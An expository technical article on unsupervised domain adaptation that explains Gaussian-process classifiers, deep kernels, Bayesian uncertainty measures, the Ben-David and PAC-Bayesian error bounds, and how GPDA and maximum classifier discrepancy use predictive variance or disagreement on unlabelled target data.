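# Classifier Uncertainty and Predictive Variance under Domain Shift: Gaussian-Process and Bayesian Domain Adaptation

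## What does it mean to treat a classifier as a distribution over functions?

Domain adaptation deals with classifiers applied to data unlike the data they learned from. In object recognition, this difference can greatly reduce accuracy. For the public challenge *VisDA*, Peng, Usman and colleagues (2017) rendered 152,397 images of 3D models in twelve categories, including buses, knives and horses, and trained AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network, to classify them. Mean accuracy was 99.92% on rendered images held back from training, but 28.12% on photographs of the same categories. For bicycles and people, accuracy on photographs was below 4%, worse than random guessing. The photographs were not especially hard, since AlexNet reached 87.26% when trained on photographs. The network had also already learned from photographs, because its starting weights came from training on ImageNet,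 a large photographic collection.

In this example, the rendered images are the source domain, the distribution that supplies labelled training data, and the photographs are the target domain, where the classifier must work. Domain shift is any difference between the source and target distributions of (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label. Covariate shift is the special case in which the distribution of inputs changes but p(y | x), the relation between input and label, stays the same. The move from renderings to photographs is roughly a covariate shift, because a picture of a truck should be labelled "truck" in either domain. If the target domain were instead a hospital whose doctors used a different diagnostic threshold from those at the source, p(y | x) would change.

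Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a classifier on labelled source data and unlabelled target data. *Unsupervised Visual Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Sahu and colleagues, 2019) presents GPDA, a Gaussian-process method that penalises predictive variance on the target data. The paper defines the goal of adaptation as finding the classifier with the lowest error rate on the target distribution, assuming both domains share the same set of classes. Nobody can compute that error rate without target labels, but we can compute how much several classifiers that are all good on the source data differ on a target input.

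Bayesian statistics supplies the several classifiers. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights w of a network, and multiplies it by the probability that those weights give to the labelled data D. Normalising the product gives the posterior, p(w | D). Ordinary training keeps only the weights with the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The Bayesian model average instead averages the predictions of all weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports cases where this average does worse than the single MAP network. The signal on unlabelled data comes from the spread of the individual predictions around the average.

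### A Gaussian process by hand

A Gaussian process puts a probability distribution directly on functions, rather than describing them through weights. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) define it in the *Regression* chapter of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the random variables are the values f(x) of an unknown function at every possible input. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. The usual example is the squared-exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is the length scale, roughly how far the input must move before the function can change much.

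Suppose there are n training inputs with observed values y, each carrying Gaussian noise of variance σ². Let K be the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and c the list of kernel values between a new input x and each training input. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior at x is Gaussian, with

mean: m(x) = cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance: v(x) = k(x, x) − cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹c

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed values. The variance at x is the prior variance, k(x, x), minus a reduction that depends on how the training inputs relate to x.

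For example, with one noise-free observation, a prior variance of 1 and a length scale of 1, K is 1. At distance r from the observation, c is exp(−r²/2) and the posterior variance is 1 − exp(−r²). The table assumes an observed value of 1 and also gives the variance for a length scale of 3.

| Distance from the observation | Posterior mean, ℓ = 1 | Posterior variance, ℓ = 1 | Posterior variance, ℓ = 3 |
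|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.36 |

At distance 2 the observation has almost no influence, and the posterior is nearly the same as the prior. The variance does not depend on the observed value, as Rasmussen and Williams point out for Gaussian-process regression generally, so changing the 1 to 100 would leave both variance columns the same. The variance measures distance from the training inputs, on a scale set by the kernel. It does not measure whether the prediction is wrong, and only experiments can show whether error is correlated with distance on a given target domain.

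The last column should cause some unease. At distance 2 the variance drops from 0.98 to 0.36 because the kernel changed, with no new data at all. So the choice of kernel needs discipline, and the customary source of it is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels after averaging over all functions:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term of the log marginal likelihood rewards fit to the data and the second penalises complexity. Rasmussen and Williams generated data with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fixed the length scale at 3. The best explanation was then a slowly varying function with heavy noise, whose standard deviation was 0.89. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher at the true settings.

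### From values to classes

A class label is not a number on a scale, so classification needs another layer. Williams and Barber (1998), in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, give each class its own latent function, a hidden real-valued score with an independent Gaussian-process prior, and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(class j | x) = exp(fⱼ(x)) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ(x))

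Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

In regression, the prior and the noise are both Gaussian, and a product of Gaussians is Gaussian, so the posterior has a closed form. In classification, the prior is multiplied by one softmax factor per training example. These factors are not Gaussian, and the integral that normalises the product has no closed form.

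The usual solution is to approximate the true posterior with a Gaussian, which can be chosen in several ways. Laplace's approximation finds the peak of the posterior and matches the curvature there. Expectation propagation adjusts the Gaussian step by step until its moments at each training point fit. Variational methods maximise a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, compared these with long runs of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method accurate enough to serve as the reference. On a toy posterior with two training points, the divergence from the exact answer was 0.118 for expectation propagation (as good as any Gaussian can do), 0.557 for Laplace and 3.546 for one variational bound. They recommend expectation propagation unless computing time is very short. Differences of this size matter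 to anyone who wants to use the spread of the posterior as a signal, because the same model and data yield different variances under different approximations.

A label also carries much less information than a value. If we replace the table's single observation with a label in a two-class problem, use the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−f)) instead of the softmax, and apply Laplace's approximation, the variance at the labelled input falls only from 1 to about 0.81, whereas a noise-free value reduced it to 0. The labels now affect the variance too, but only through the curvature at the peak.

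The computing time for a standard Gaussian-process classifier grows with the cube of the number of training examples. Williams and Barber needed about 24 hours on a 1990s workstation for a dataset of 214 pieces of glass in six classes.

### Deep kernels

The squared-exponential kernel compares inputs by Euclidean distance, which has little to do with content when the inputs are grids of pixels. A photograph shifted a few pixels to the left may be further from the original than a photograph of something else is. For images, this is a worse defect than the computation the kernel requires.

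In *Deep Kernel Learning* (2015), Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues pass each input through a neural network g and apply an ordinary kernel to the resulting features, giving the kernel k(g(x), g(x′)). They fit the network's weights and the kernel's settings together by maximising the marginal likelihood, and use an interpolation scheme so that the computation needed for training grows only linearly with the number of examples. On Kin40k, a regression benchmark with 40,000 examples, the root-mean-square error was 0.34 for a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, 0.11 for a neural network alone, and 0.05 for the deep kernel. *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning* (2016) extended the approach to classification and to training on small batches.

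Some versions, including Kim and colleagues' GPDA, replace the ordinary kernel with the inner product of the learned features, φ(x)ᵀφ(x′). Each latent function is then a weighted sum of features with Gaussian weights, so the Gaussian process amounts to Bayesian inference over the last layer of a network. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) also describe this equivalence in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*. It reduces computation by avoiding the need to store or invert an n-by-n matrix. More recently, *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* (2026) develops a theory of learned feature maps of this sort and reports strong results on tabular benchmarks.

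The saving has a drawback, which *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows for random Fourier features, another finite feature map. With finitely many features, the variance shrinks towards zero everywhere as training data accumulate, even in regions that hold no data. In the paper's one-dimensional demonstration, the uncertainty band outside the training range was wide after 1,000 examples, but after a million it looked the same as the band inside. The argument should apply to any fixed, finite feature map once the training data cover all of its directions. Variance in a model like GPDA is therefore a looser measure of distance than the table suggests.

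A second hazard affects deep kernels of every type. The network can give an unfamiliar input the same features as a training example, and the Gaussian process then assigns it the same low uncertainty as a familiar input. To study this feature collapse, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained deep kernels on CIFAR-10, small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether uncertainty could separate them from SVHN, photographs of house numbers. The score is the probability that a random house number gets higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image, so 0.5 is chance. One standard deep kernel scored 0.498, although it classified CIFAR-10 with 93.6% accuracy. With a network built to roughly preserve distances between inputs, the score was 0.959. The two networks also differ in architecture, so the distance constraint may not account for all of the improvement. The first result still shows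 that a classifier can be accurate on its source domain while its uncertainty is no better than chance at detecting inputs from another.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Ober and colleagues fitted a deep kernel to 200 points in one dimension and got a jagged curve, worse than the same network produced without the Gaussian process. Correlations between points were close to 1 almost everywhere. Their explanation starts from a theorem that if the kernel has an adjustable overall scale, the fit term of the marginal likelihood equals −n/2 at the optimum for any kernel. Kernels then differ in the complexity term, which a flexible network can shrink by making all the points highly correlated.

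Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025) reply in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* that the best overall scale depends on the kernel and the labels, which reintroduces a fit term. If the argument held, they say, plain squared-exponential kernels would learn enormous length scales and draw nearly straight lines, which they don't. The reply's algebra is right, and it refutes any claim that the marginal likelihood must correlate all the data points. It is less effective against the experiment, because a kernel with one length scale lacks the freedom that Ober and colleagues blame for the overfitting, and the reply doesn't remove the jagged curves they observed. Wilson and colleagues also accept that the objective can overfit and that much depends on how one trains. Ober and colleagues found that training on small batches reduces the problem and that a fully Bayesian treatment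 of the network can avoid it.

### Other ways to get many classifiers

A Gaussian process is one way to get a posterior. Other methods keep an ordinary neural network and estimate a distribution over its weights. The most faithful of these, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, draws samples by simulating a particle's motion over the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues needed several hours on eight graphics processors to run it on quite small networks. Most work uses methods that need less computation.

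Variational Bayesian networks give each weight a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a standard deviation. Drawing one value for every weight produces one classifier. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, which learns the means and standard deviations by gradient descent. The algorithm minimizes the variational free energy, which is the sum of the expected misfit to the labels and the divergence of the weight distribution from the prior. *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) explains that, with a prior centred on zero, this divergence acts like weight decay on the means, at a rate set by the standard deviations.

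Monte Carlo dropout is easier still. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. If it is left on at prediction time and the same input is run through the network several times, each pass uses a slightly different classifier. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) shows that dropout training is a form of approximate inference in a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes in which each feeds the next. The exact result requires dropout before every weight layer, a condition stated in the appendix, so it doesn't cover a network that uses dropout only near its output.

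The Laplace approximation, used earlier for function values, can also be applied to a network's weights. After normal training, the method centres a Gaussian on the trained weights, with a width determined by the curvature of the posterior. It appeals to developers of software such as *laplax* (2025) because it works on models that are already trained. The full curvature matrix of a large network is too big to store, so in practice people approximate that matrix as well.

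A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture, each trained from different random starting weights, and it does not require a posterior. Izmailov and colleagues use ten networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) presents the method as a non-Bayesian alternative. The spread in an ensemble reflects where separate training runs happen to end, so it is a posterior only in a loose sense, although one can compute averages and variances from it in the same way.

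Ensembles and dropout need several passes through a network for each prediction, whereas a deep kernel needs one.

### Variance is not entropy

Predictive variance and predictive entropy are two ways to measure how uncertain a collection of classifiers is about an input. Predictive variance is how much the input's score varies from classifier to classifier. Predictive entropy is how spread out the class probabilities are after averaging over the classifiers. If every classifier gives the same score, and that score makes all classes equally likely, the variance is zero but the entropy is at its maximum.

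In a two-class problem, the averaged prediction doesn't show whether the classifiers agree. If every classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5 for an input, the average is 50/50 and its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. The variance of the predicted probability across classifiers is zero. If instead half the classifiers are certain of one class and half are certain of the other, the average and its entropy are the same, but the variance is 0.25, the largest possible value.

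The entropy of the classifiers' average prediction exactly equals the average entropy of their individual predictions plus the information that the label would give about which classifier is right. The first term measures how uncertain the individual classifiers are, and the second measures how much they disagree. With two classes, if every classifier predicts 50/50, the sum is 1 + 0 bits. If half the classifiers are certain of one class and half are certain of the other, it is 0 + 1 bits.

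The average entropy of the individual classifiers corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from inherently ambiguous labels. The remainder corresponds to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right classifier. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* makes much the same distinction, between uncertainty about a particular observation and uncertainty about which network is appropriate. If a photograph is so blurred that people cannot tell whether it shows a car or a truck, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and more training data will not reduce it. The uncertainty about a crisp photograph of a truck from an angle that no rendering included is epistemic, and a few labelled examples might resolve it. Domain shift mainly adds epistemic uncertainty. During training, a penalty on entropy pushes the classifiers towards confident predictions even on the blurred photograph. A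 penalty on variance does not, because the variance is already zero when every classifier predicts 50/50.

In GPDA and other Gaussian-process classifiers, the variance is that of the latent score, before the softmax or logistic function, so it does not by itself determine whether the classifiers agree on a label. Suppose half the classifiers give an input a score of 6 and half give it a score of 10. The variance is 4, but the logistic function turns both scores into probabilities above 0.99, and every classifier picks the same class. If the scores are −0.5 and 0.5 instead, the variance is only 0.25, but half the classifiers pick one class and half pick the other. Agreement depends on how widely the scores are spread relative to their distance from the decision boundary.

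## Why might disagreement among classifiers reveal errors on the target data?

When two classifiers give different labels to the same input, at least one of them is wrong. This is true whether or not we know the correct label, so disagreement on unlabelled target data is direct evidence of error. Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because two classifiers can make the same mistake. Much of the theory of domain adaptation concerns the additional conditions needed for low disagreement to imply low error.

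### The worst pair of classifiers

The standard result is a bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2006 and extended in 2010. Take a two-class problem and a set of candidate classifiers. Let e_S(h) and e_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on the source and target domains, and let d_S(h, h′) and d_T(h, h′) be the share of inputs in each domain on which h and h′ disagree. Then every candidate h satisfies

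e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + max |d_S(h₁, h₂) − d_T(h₁, h₂)| + λ

The maximum is over all pairs of candidates. The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error, e_S(h\*) + e_T(h\*), that any single candidate h\* achieves.

The bound follows from combining three inequalities. On the target domain, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h\* or where h\* is wrong, so e_T(h) ≤ d_T(h, h\*) + e_T(h\*). The target disagreement d_T(h, h\*) exceeds the source disagreement d_S(h, h\*) by at most the maximum in the bound's middle term. On the source domain, h and h\* disagree only where one of them is wrong, so d_S(h, h\*) ≤ e_S(h) + e_S(h\*).

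Source labels give the first term and unlabelled inputs from both domains give the second, but λ requires target labels. If λ is large, no candidate does well in both domains, and *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) states that there is then no way to adapt from this source to this target. Later bounds often have the same problem. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates 24 groups of bounds and marks 16 of them as containing a term that nobody can estimate from the available data. The survey also lists several impossibility theorems for unlabelled target data, even under covariate shift.

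The middle term simplifies if every candidate fits the source data almost perfectly. Two such classifiers rarely disagree on the source domain, so d_S is negligible and the term reduces to the largest d_T(h₁, h₂), called the maximum classifier discrepancy. Suppose each candidate errs on at most 1% of source inputs, the most discrepant pair disagrees on 25% of target inputs, and λ is 3%. Then each candidate's target error is at most 29%.

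Kim and colleagues describe an earlier method that reduces this quantity through adversarial training. It trains two classifiers to disagree as much as possible on target inputs while still fitting the source labels, and trains the features they use to reduce that disagreement. Such training is hard to balance and sensitive to initialization. GPDA avoids it by using the Gaussian-process posterior as its set of candidate classifiers and making typical draws from that posterior agree.

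The Ben-David bound motivates GPDA, but GPDA loses the bound's guarantee by replacing the maximum disagreement with an average over the posterior. The bound holds because the maximum covers every pair of classifiers, including h and the unknown h\*. The average is never larger than the maximum, so a low average does not imply a low maximum. If h\* has very little posterior probability, the average may carry almost no information about it.

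Two lines of recent work tighten the worst-case approach. In one, *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the source-error term from the bound. The method looks for an h that disagrees with every candidate f on the target domain no more often than f errs on the source domain, plus a small slack. Applying this condition to h\* gives e_T(h) ≤ λ + slack, and checking it requires no target labels. The condition is a softer version of maximum classifier discrepancy because h must agree closely with candidates that are excellent on the source data, but may differ on 40% of target inputs from one that errs on 40% of source inputs. If the domains are identical and the best candidate errs on 10% of inputs, the older form of the bound allows an error of 30% and the new one 20%. In general, the slack still includes a measure of the difference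 between the domains, and the bound still includes λ, which is unavoidable in the worst case. Stavropoulos also warns that a common remedy, reweighting the source data to resemble the target, can increase λ without limit and without any visible sign.

The other line of work treats the true labelling as another classifier. The increase in h's error from source to target equals the increase in its disagreement with the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) therefore train a critic to disagree with h on the target domain while agreeing with it on the source domain. The critic's gap is the increase in its disagreement with h from source to target. If this gap is at least as large as the true labels' gap, it bounds the increase in error with no λ. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that the usual training losses for the critic may not find the largest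 gap even with unlimited data, which undermines that condition. *ODD* (2025) extends the bound to cases where λ is not zero.

### The average pair

The posterior average has a theory of its own, from the PAC-Bayesian tradition, which bounds the error of classifiers drawn at random from a distribution. Its starting point is an exact identity that Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2016), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, build on. Draw two classifiers independently from the posterior and apply both to the same two-class input. There are three cases:

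| Outcome | Number of errors | Disagreements | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One right, one wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the number of errors equals the disagreements plus twice the shared errors. Averaging over inputs and pairs of classifiers, then halving, gives

expected error = ½ × disagreement + joint error

Expected error is the error rate of one random draw from the posterior. Disagreement is the probability that two draws give different labels, and joint error is the probability that both are wrong. With two classes, expected error equals half the disagreement plus the joint error. Disagreement can be estimated from unlabeled target data, so it reveals part of the expected target error, but measuring the joint error requires labels.

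With more than two classes, two classifiers can both be wrong and still disagree, for example when one calls a truck a bus and the other calls it a train. The equation then becomes an upper bound on the expected error. Half the disagreement rate is still a lower bound, because at least one classifier is wrong whenever two disagree. If draws from a posterior disagree on 40% of the photographs in *VisDA*, which has twelve classes, their average error is at least 20%.

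Suppose that, for a single two-class input, a classifier drawn from the posterior is wrong with probability p. Two independent draws disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) and are both wrong with probability p². The error probability is therefore half the disagreement probability plus the probability that both are wrong, since p(1 − p) + p² = p. If we record each classifier's vote as 0 or 1, the variance of the votes is p(1 − p), which is half the disagreement probability. Predictive variance stands in for error in this sense, but this is the variance of the votes, not of the latent scores that GPDA computes.

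The formula is symmetric, so an input on which 30% of classifiers err has the same disagreement, 0.42, as one on which 70% err. The variance is largest when the posterior splits evenly, and it falls off in the same way whether the majority is right or wrong.

### Errors that all the classifiers share

Two posteriors can have the same expected error but very different levels of disagreement among their classifiers. In one, a different 30% of the classifiers might err on each input, while in the other, all the classifiers err on the same 30% of inputs.

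| | 30% of classifiers err on every input | All classifiers err on the same 30% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.42 | 0 |
| Joint error | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Expected error | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Error of the majority vote | 0 | 0.30 |

Variance cannot detect any of the errors in the last column. Worse, a training procedure that penalises only variance could move a posterior from the middle column to the last one. The penalty would fall to zero and the expected error would stay the same, but the majority vote, which had made no errors, would be wrong on 30% of inputs.

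The majority vote matters because people usually deploy a combined prediction, not a random draw. A result known as the C-bound, which Germain and colleagues use, limits the vote's error to

1 − (1 − 2 × expected error)² / (1 − 2 × disagreement)

For the middle column this is 1 − 0.16/0.16 = 0, which is exactly right. For the last column it is 0.84, which is true but too large to be useful. Germain and colleagues point out that, at a fixed expected error, more disagreement is better for the vote. Reducing disagreement helps only if the joint error does not rise to compensate.

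Recent PAC-Bayesian work has focused on this gap between randomly drawn classifiers and the classifier in use. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) notes that most analyses do not directly control the majority vote's own error, and that the bound combining joint error with disagreement explicitly accounts for how well the voters complement one another. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) gets from the posterior's expected error to the error of one fixed classifier by also bounding how often random draws err where that classifier is right and where it is wrong. Both extra quantities require labels, so the difficulty remains on the target domain.

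### Bounding the joint error on the target domain

Only the source domain has the labels needed to measure joint error. Germain and colleagues carry the measurement over to the target domain with a density ratio, which compares how common each example is in the two domains. Their bound is

expected target error ≤ ½ d_T + β_q × (e_S)^(1 − 1/q) + η

The term d_T is the posterior's disagreement on the target domain, and e_S is now its joint error on the source domain. The factor β_q summarises the ratio of target density to source density over input-label pairs. It is the q-th root of the average, over the source domain, of the ratio's q-th power. As q grows, β_q approaches the largest ratio and the exponent on e_S approaches 1. The last term, η, is the probability of target examples of a kind that the source domain never produces, multiplied by the worst error rate that any candidate has on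 them.

Suppose classifiers drawn from the posterior disagree on 10% of target inputs, and their joint error on the source domain is 1%. Suppose also that 2% of target examples fall outside the source domain, and that within it no example is more than three times as common in the target domain as in the source. If β is the largest ratio, 3, and the worst-case error outside the source domain is 1, the bound is half the disagreement plus three times the joint error plus 0.02, or 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.10. With q = 2, the bound would use the square root of the joint error, 0.1, and the middle term would be at least about 0.1.

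When the two domains are the same, β is 1, η is 0 and the bound becomes the identity again. Under covariate shift, if the source domain covers every target input, the expected target error exactly equals half the target disagreement plus the source joint error, with each source example weighted by its density ratio. An accurate estimate of that ratio would therefore give the target error without any target labels.

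This is unlikely for images. Hardly any photograph could have come from the renderer that made the *VisDA* source images, so at the pixel level almost the whole target domain counts towards η. When η is too large, Germain and colleagues suggest learning features that bring the domains together. However, the density ratio compares the domains on inputs together with their labels, and features can merge classes that should stay separate. If the network gives photographs of trucks the same features as renderings of buses, the inputs overlap, but the labelled examples do not because their labels differ.

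The 2017 paper also has a bound closer to Ben-David's, in which the expected target error is at most the expected source error, plus half the difference in disagreement between domains, plus the difference in joint error. The difference in joint error depends on the posterior, so training can increase it while reducing the disagreement. The 2016 bound has the advantage that β and η are constants as long as the input representation is fixed. Methods with learned features lose this advantage if they measure the domains in feature space.

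For linear classifiers, the posterior can be a Gaussian with unit variance centred on one weight vector. The disagreement on an input then depends only on its scaled distance from the decision boundary. It is 0.50 at distance 0, 0.27 at distance 1 and 0.04 at distance 2. Minimising disagreement therefore moves the boundary away from the target inputs, regardless of which side of it they fall on.

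### Why unlabelled inputs leave the posterior unchanged

A Bayesian might hope that the target inputs would show which side is right. Under the standard model they cannot, as Seeger (2000), in *Input-dependent Regularization of Conditional Density Models*, proved in a few lines. Let θ determine how labels depend on inputs and μ determine how inputs are distributed. The standard model gives θ and μ independent priors, so after seeing everything,

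p(θ, μ | data) ∝ [p(labels | labelled inputs, θ) p(θ)] × [p(all inputs | μ) p(μ)]

The unlabelled inputs appear only in the second bracket and θ appears only in the first, so averaging over μ leaves the posterior for θ unchanged by the unlabelled data, however much there is. The argument applies to Gaussian-process classifiers, in which θ is the latent function, and to networks with a Gaussian prior on the weights. It holds even if the unlabelled inputs don't come from the source distribution, and Zhou and Levine (2021), in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*, start from the same obstacle in that case.

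The target inputs show where classifiers from the posterior disagree, but not which ones to keep. Penalizing variance on the target data therefore adds an assumption that the standard model lacks.

Seeger's remedy is to let the prior for θ depend on μ, so that knowing how the inputs are distributed changes one's beliefs about the labelling. One of his examples is fitting a kernel partly to unlabelled data, and methods that tune a deep kernel on target inputs do something similar. The gain can be large. In the extreme case where the unlabelled data reveal the exact distribution of each class, only the class names remain to be assigned, and with two classes there are two ways to do this. But if the assumed link between inputs and labels is wrong and rigid, the posterior concentrates on the wrong classifiers, and more unlabelled data usually makes this worse.

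Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, work out what disagreement would mean if such a prior were correct. They assume that the source distribution, the target distribution and the true classifier are drawn together from a known distribution. The true classifier is then a draw from the posterior, so the expected error of another random draw equals the posterior's disagreement, because both are the probability that two draws differ. If 30% of the posterior favours one label on every input and 70% favours the other, a random draw errs 42% of the time and the majority vote errs 30% of the time, which is the lowest error any learner can achieve here. Their general lower bound uses the entropy of the posterior's predicted labels (0.88 bits in this example), and for two classes it also implies an error of at least 30%.

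Dong and colleagues offer this as a corrective to worst-case bounds, which they consider far too pessimistic because rare, hard cases dominate them. The criticism is fair, but the alternative relies heavily on the prior. With a correct prior, it is practically impossible for the posterior to be unanimous and wrong on 30% of inputs, as in the table above. A network trained on renderings has no such prior for photographs. Many networks trained on the same renderings might well share AlexNet's systematic errors on bicycles and people in *VisDA*.

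### Sparse boundaries and clear labels

The most common assumption linking inputs to labels is the cluster assumption: inputs form clusters, each cluster belongs to one class, and few inputs lie between clusters. A good decision boundary then runs through a sparse region. In a survey of semi-supervised learning, Mey and Loog describe this assumption as strong enough to make learning exponentially fast. The 2016 bound fits the assumption well because target disagreement is low when a linear boundary passes between the clusters.

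Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, turned the idea into a training objective. Their prior favours classifiers whose predicted class probabilities have low entropy, which encodes the assumption that the classes overlap little. Training maximises the log-probability of the known labels minus a weight times the entropy of the predictions on unlabelled inputs. If the classifier is smooth, its predictions are uncertain in a band around the boundary, and each unlabelled input in the band adds to the penalty, so the penalty is lowest when the band contains few inputs. Without smoothness, a classifier could switch abruptly between neighbouring points in the middle of a cluster and incur almost no penalty.

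They tested the method on two Gaussian classes in 50 dimensions, across 75 combinations of class overlap and sample size. Its average error was 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for logistic regression that ignored the unlabelled inputs and 10.4% for logistic regression given all the labels. Most of the benefit came when the classes were well separated. In another test, they drew the true boundary through the middle of each cluster, so the clusters carried no information about the labels. A Gaussian mixture model got steadily worse as unlabelled data was added. Entropy minimisation did about as well as training on the labelled data alone, because cross-validation had reduced the weight on the entropy term almost to zero.

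Unsupervised domain adaptation lacks that safeguard, because cross-validation would need labelled examples from the target domain and there are none. An entropy or variance penalty could easily pass validation on source labels and still harm performance on the target.

Clusters can also reflect something other than the class of interest. Grandvalet and Bengio tried to recognise seven emotions in 375 photographs of faces, several of each person. Nearest-neighbour classification had an error of 63.1%, probably because the most similar picture often showed the same person with a different expression. Kernel logistic regression had an error of 53.6%, and adding the entropy term reduced it to 52.0%, a difference within the reported margin of error.

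Zhou and Levine extend the assumption to shifted data by supposing that target inputs also have clear labels. A classifier that separates cars from bicycles will mostly receive pictures of one or the other, even if the camera or the weather has changed. The assumption is reasonable for many collections of photographs, but less so for a hospital whose patients include many borderline cases, or for photographs too blurred for people to label.

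If target inputs have clear labels, that justifies penalising entropy more readily than penalising variance. Zhou and Levine's prior applies to each classifier's predictions separately, so confident classifiers can satisfy it while contradicting one another. Their method, BACS, relies on this remaining disagreement, averaging several classifiers because any single one trained this way is likely to be overconfident. Kim and colleagues present GPDA's objective as another way of placing decision boundaries where data are sparse, which accurately describes the part that widens margins. Penalising the variance itself seems to need the further assumption that the source labels would determine the target labels given the right features.

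Even when all of these conditions hold, classifiers can agree on the wrong answer. Suppose inputs are points on a line, with negative source examples at −2 and positive ones at 2. Half the target inputs are at 1 and are negative, and half are at 5 and are positive. A threshold at 1.5 classifies everything correctly in both domains, so λ is zero, the shift is a pure covariate shift, and the labels are unambiguous. Any threshold between −2 and 2 fits the source data. If the posterior is uniform over that range, three quarters of its classifiers wrongly call the inputs at 1 positive. Disagreement there is 0.375, which correctly indicates that errors are likely.

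Training can now remove the disagreement by moving all the thresholds below 1 or all of them above it. Both choices reduce the variance to zero, but the target error is 50% with the thresholds below 1 and zero with them above it. A preference for wide margins leads to the first choice, because the gap between −2 and 1 is three times as wide as the gap between 1 and 2. That choice would be right three times in four if true thresholds were spread evenly over the range, but it is wrong here. The Ben-David bound stays at 50% after the posterior's own disagreement has vanished, because it still includes every threshold consistent with the source data.

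## How does Gaussian-process domain adaptation penalise predictive variance?

GPDA replaces an adversarial algorithm with a calculation on a posterior. Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, introduced the adversarial algorithm. It has a feature network G, which turns an image into a list of features, and two classifiers, F₁ and F₂, which turn the features into class probabilities. The classifiers share G but start from different random weights. Their discrepancy on an image is the average absolute difference between their probabilities over the K classes:

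d = (1/K) Σₖ |p₁ₖ − p₂ₖ|

If F₁ gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and F₂ gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the discrepancy is 0.8/3, or 0.27. Training repeats three steps:

1. Train G, F₁ and F₂ to classify the labelled source images correctly.
2. Hold G fixed. Train F₁ and F₂ to increase their discrepancy on target images while still classifying the source images correctly.
3. Hold F₁ and F₂ fixed. Train G to reduce the discrepancy on target images.

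Two classifiers that fit the source data can disagree only where those data do not determine the label, so training them to disagree on target images identifies those outside the source domain. The feature generator G then changes the features of those images so that both classifiers agree.

Saito and colleagues tried this on two interlocking crescents of points, one per class, and made the target domain by rotating the source by 30 degrees. After ordinary training on the source points, the two classifiers had nearly the same boundary, despite their different starting weights. Training them to disagree pulled the boundaries far apart on the target points. With all three steps, the classifiers agreed again and labelled most target points correctly. The first result matters for GPDA too, because it shows that two ordinary classifiers can agree on a target domain that neither has adapted to.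 To find disagreement, a method has to either train the classifiers to disagree or use a posterior wide enough to include classifiers that do.

The scheme is still in use. *Boundary-aware Prototype-driven Adversarial Alignment for Cross-Corpus EEG Emotion Recognition* (2026) applies it to recognising emotions from EEG recordings when the training and test data come from different collections.

### Why the adversarial version is hard to train

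The classifiers are trained to raise the discrepancy on target images and the feature network is trained to lower it, so no single loss falls as training proceeds. Training must instead reach an equilibrium, where neither the classifiers nor the feature network can improve by changing their own weights. Kim and colleagues note that reaching a good equilibrium depends heavily on the optimiser's settings.

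The problem appears in a game where one player chooses x to minimise 0.05x² + xy and the other chooses y to minimise 0.05y² − xy. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps simultaneously, they converge to it only when the learning rate is below about 0.198. At higher rates they spiral away from it. Without the xy terms, which set the players against each other, they converge at any rate below 20.

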